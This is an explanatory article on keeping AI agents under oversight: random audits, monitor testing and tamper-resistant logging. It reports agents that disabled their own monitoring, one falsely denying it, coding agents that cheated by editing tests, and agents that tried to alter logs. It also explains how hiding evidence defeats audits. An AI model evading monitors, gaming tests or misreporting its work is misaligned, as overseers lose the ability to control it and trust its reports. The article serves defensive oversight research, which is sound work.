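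OpenAI discovered a second case three days later. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new system and disconnected the program from its monitor to make the code match an example. It then told the user it had not removed the monitor. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI had also seen several agents start software with monitoring switched off.

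When OpenAI disclosed the cases on 20 October, it said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the company was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. The alternative is that they follow instructions too zealously. That alone would not easily explain the false denial, though the agent may have misreported its work by mistake.

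To help separate the two explanations, researchers could give agents the same instruction in a system that sends both security alerts and harmless notices, such as a daily message that a backup has finished. An overzealous agent should switch off both about equally often, while one that tends to avoid monitoring should switch off the security alerts more often.

In either case, once an agent has switched off the monitor's alerts, their absence is no longer evidence that the agent is behaving well.

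### When random audits deter

Checking an agent at random takes fewer resources than checking everything it does, and may deter faults if the agent's choices respond to the chance of getting caught. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden analysed this in an October 2026 working paper, described by Market Business News, using a model in which a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent can stay within its authority, or take an unauthorised action and put effort into hiding it.

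More frequent audits deter some agents from breaking the rules, but give those that still do so a stronger reason to hide it. A simplified example with invented numbers makes the effect easier to see. Suppose that 1,000 agents could each gain from a violation, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 10 units. Hiding a violation costs 4 units and reduces the chance that an audit finds it from 100% to 20%. If a is the chance of an audit and F is the penalty, a violation has an expected cost of

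aF in the open, or 0.2aF + 4 if hidden.

Each agent chooses the cheaper option and breaks the rule if its gain is larger than that cost:

| Chance of an audit | Penalty | Chance that an audit finds a hidden violation | Violations | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 | 20% | 600, all open | 24 |
| 10% | 100 | 20% | 400, all hidden | 8 |
| 10% | 500 | 20% | None | None |
| 10% | 500 | 0% | 600, all hidden | None |

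Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 10% reduces violations by a third, but the number found falls by two-thirds because the agents that still commit violations start hiding them. A company that counted only the violations its audits found would overestimate the improvement.

With a penalty of 500, an agent loses 14 units even when it hides a violation, which is more than any agent can gain. Auditing only 1% of actions would work equally well with a penalty of 5,000. But if an agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 4 units, neither the penalty nor the chance of an audit makes any difference. An auditor would find nothing in either of the cases in the last two rows, and so could not tell them apart.

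Gans and Holden find that infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions. Some evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the provider must be able to set a large enough penalty, and the agent must not know beforehand which actions the provider will audit. An agent that knew could break the rules when no audit was coming.

For an AI agent, the penalty is part of the objective the provider sets, so it may have to work through training. This is compatible with OpenAI's advice against penalising a model's reasoning, despite the apparent conflict, if the effect of a penalty depends on whether the agent controls the evidence. In OpenAI's case, the evidence was the model's own reasoning, and the model could leave out the incriminating part and lose little, as in the last row of the table. A penalty based on records that the agent cannot change would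 be closer to the third row.

The model also covers tasks that an agent cannot complete within the rules. If the agent gets credit only for finishing, it loses nothing by trying something unauthorised, because at worst it gets zero credit, the same as for stopping. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for recognising that the task cannot be done safely. A provider would have to check such claims, or agents might give up on tasks that were merely difficult.

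Gans and Holden derived these predictions from a theory and did not test them on real agents. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment from the same month, gives a reason to doubt that agents weigh costs in this way. Coding agents in the experiment could cheat on tests by writing code that worked only for the test cases or by editing the tests. A warning that someone would review the work deterred one of the models in the planned comparison, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in every model.

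The warning carried no penalty that the models had experienced in training, so the experiment did not directly test the audit model. But the result suggests that some violations come from unclear instructions and that a company should state its rules before it spends more on audits. The researchers also kept the record of the agents' actions outside the agents' environment, so the agents could not alter it. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents tried to modify the logs they could reach, although investigators had other records to rely on.

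### Keeping a monitor reliable as the system changes

A company needs to test its monitor again whenever the watched system changes. A new model, new tools, new instructions or code the agent has written for itself can all create faults that are new to the monitor. Old recordings are enough for the test if only the monitor has changed, but a changed agent may write and act differently, so the company needs fresh examples from the new version.

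OpenAI makes such comparisons by having different models continue the same real conversations, with personal details removed. For agents, another model imitates the tools' responses. Mistakes in the imitation can reveal that the situation is artificial, and this becomes more likely as models improve. OpenAI also uses auditing agents to provoke failures so that it can check whether its safeguards still detect and contain them.

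The tests have to be large enough to detect a decline. If a monitor caught 90 of 100 planted faults before a change and 80 of 100 afterwards, the drop would be barely larger than chance could easily produce. With 400 faults in each test, a drop from 90% to 80% would be clear.

Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of the reward is simple in principle, but the verdicts can still influence training indirectly. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. If engineers kept adjusting the training until the flags disappeared, they would select for models that evade the monitor, though much more weakly than a reward would. A second monitor that plays no part in these decisions can check for this. If the first monitor's flags fall sharply and the second's do not, the model has probably learned to evade the first.

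Records need protection from the agent as well as from accidents. An agent's account should have no permission to edit or delete its logs, or to change the settings of its monitor. Market Business News suggests considering logs outside the agent's control, limits on sensitive tools, and human approval for consequential actions. Gans and Holden's paper does not prove that any of these measures works in practice.

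A company can also have each monitor send a harmless test alert every few minutes to a separate system, which raises an alarm if one fails to arrive. This is a watchdog timer for the monitor. The test alerts must travel by the same route as real ones, or an agent could suppress the real alerts while the test alerts kept arriving. The agent must also be unable to change the system that receives the test alerts.

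Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for self-improving systems, in which one part can evaluate and halt the rest and the system cannot modify that part. That part will eventually need updating as the rest of the system improves. People would have to update it themselves, or at least test the update with faults the system has not seen, because a system that could write its own evaluator could also weaken it.
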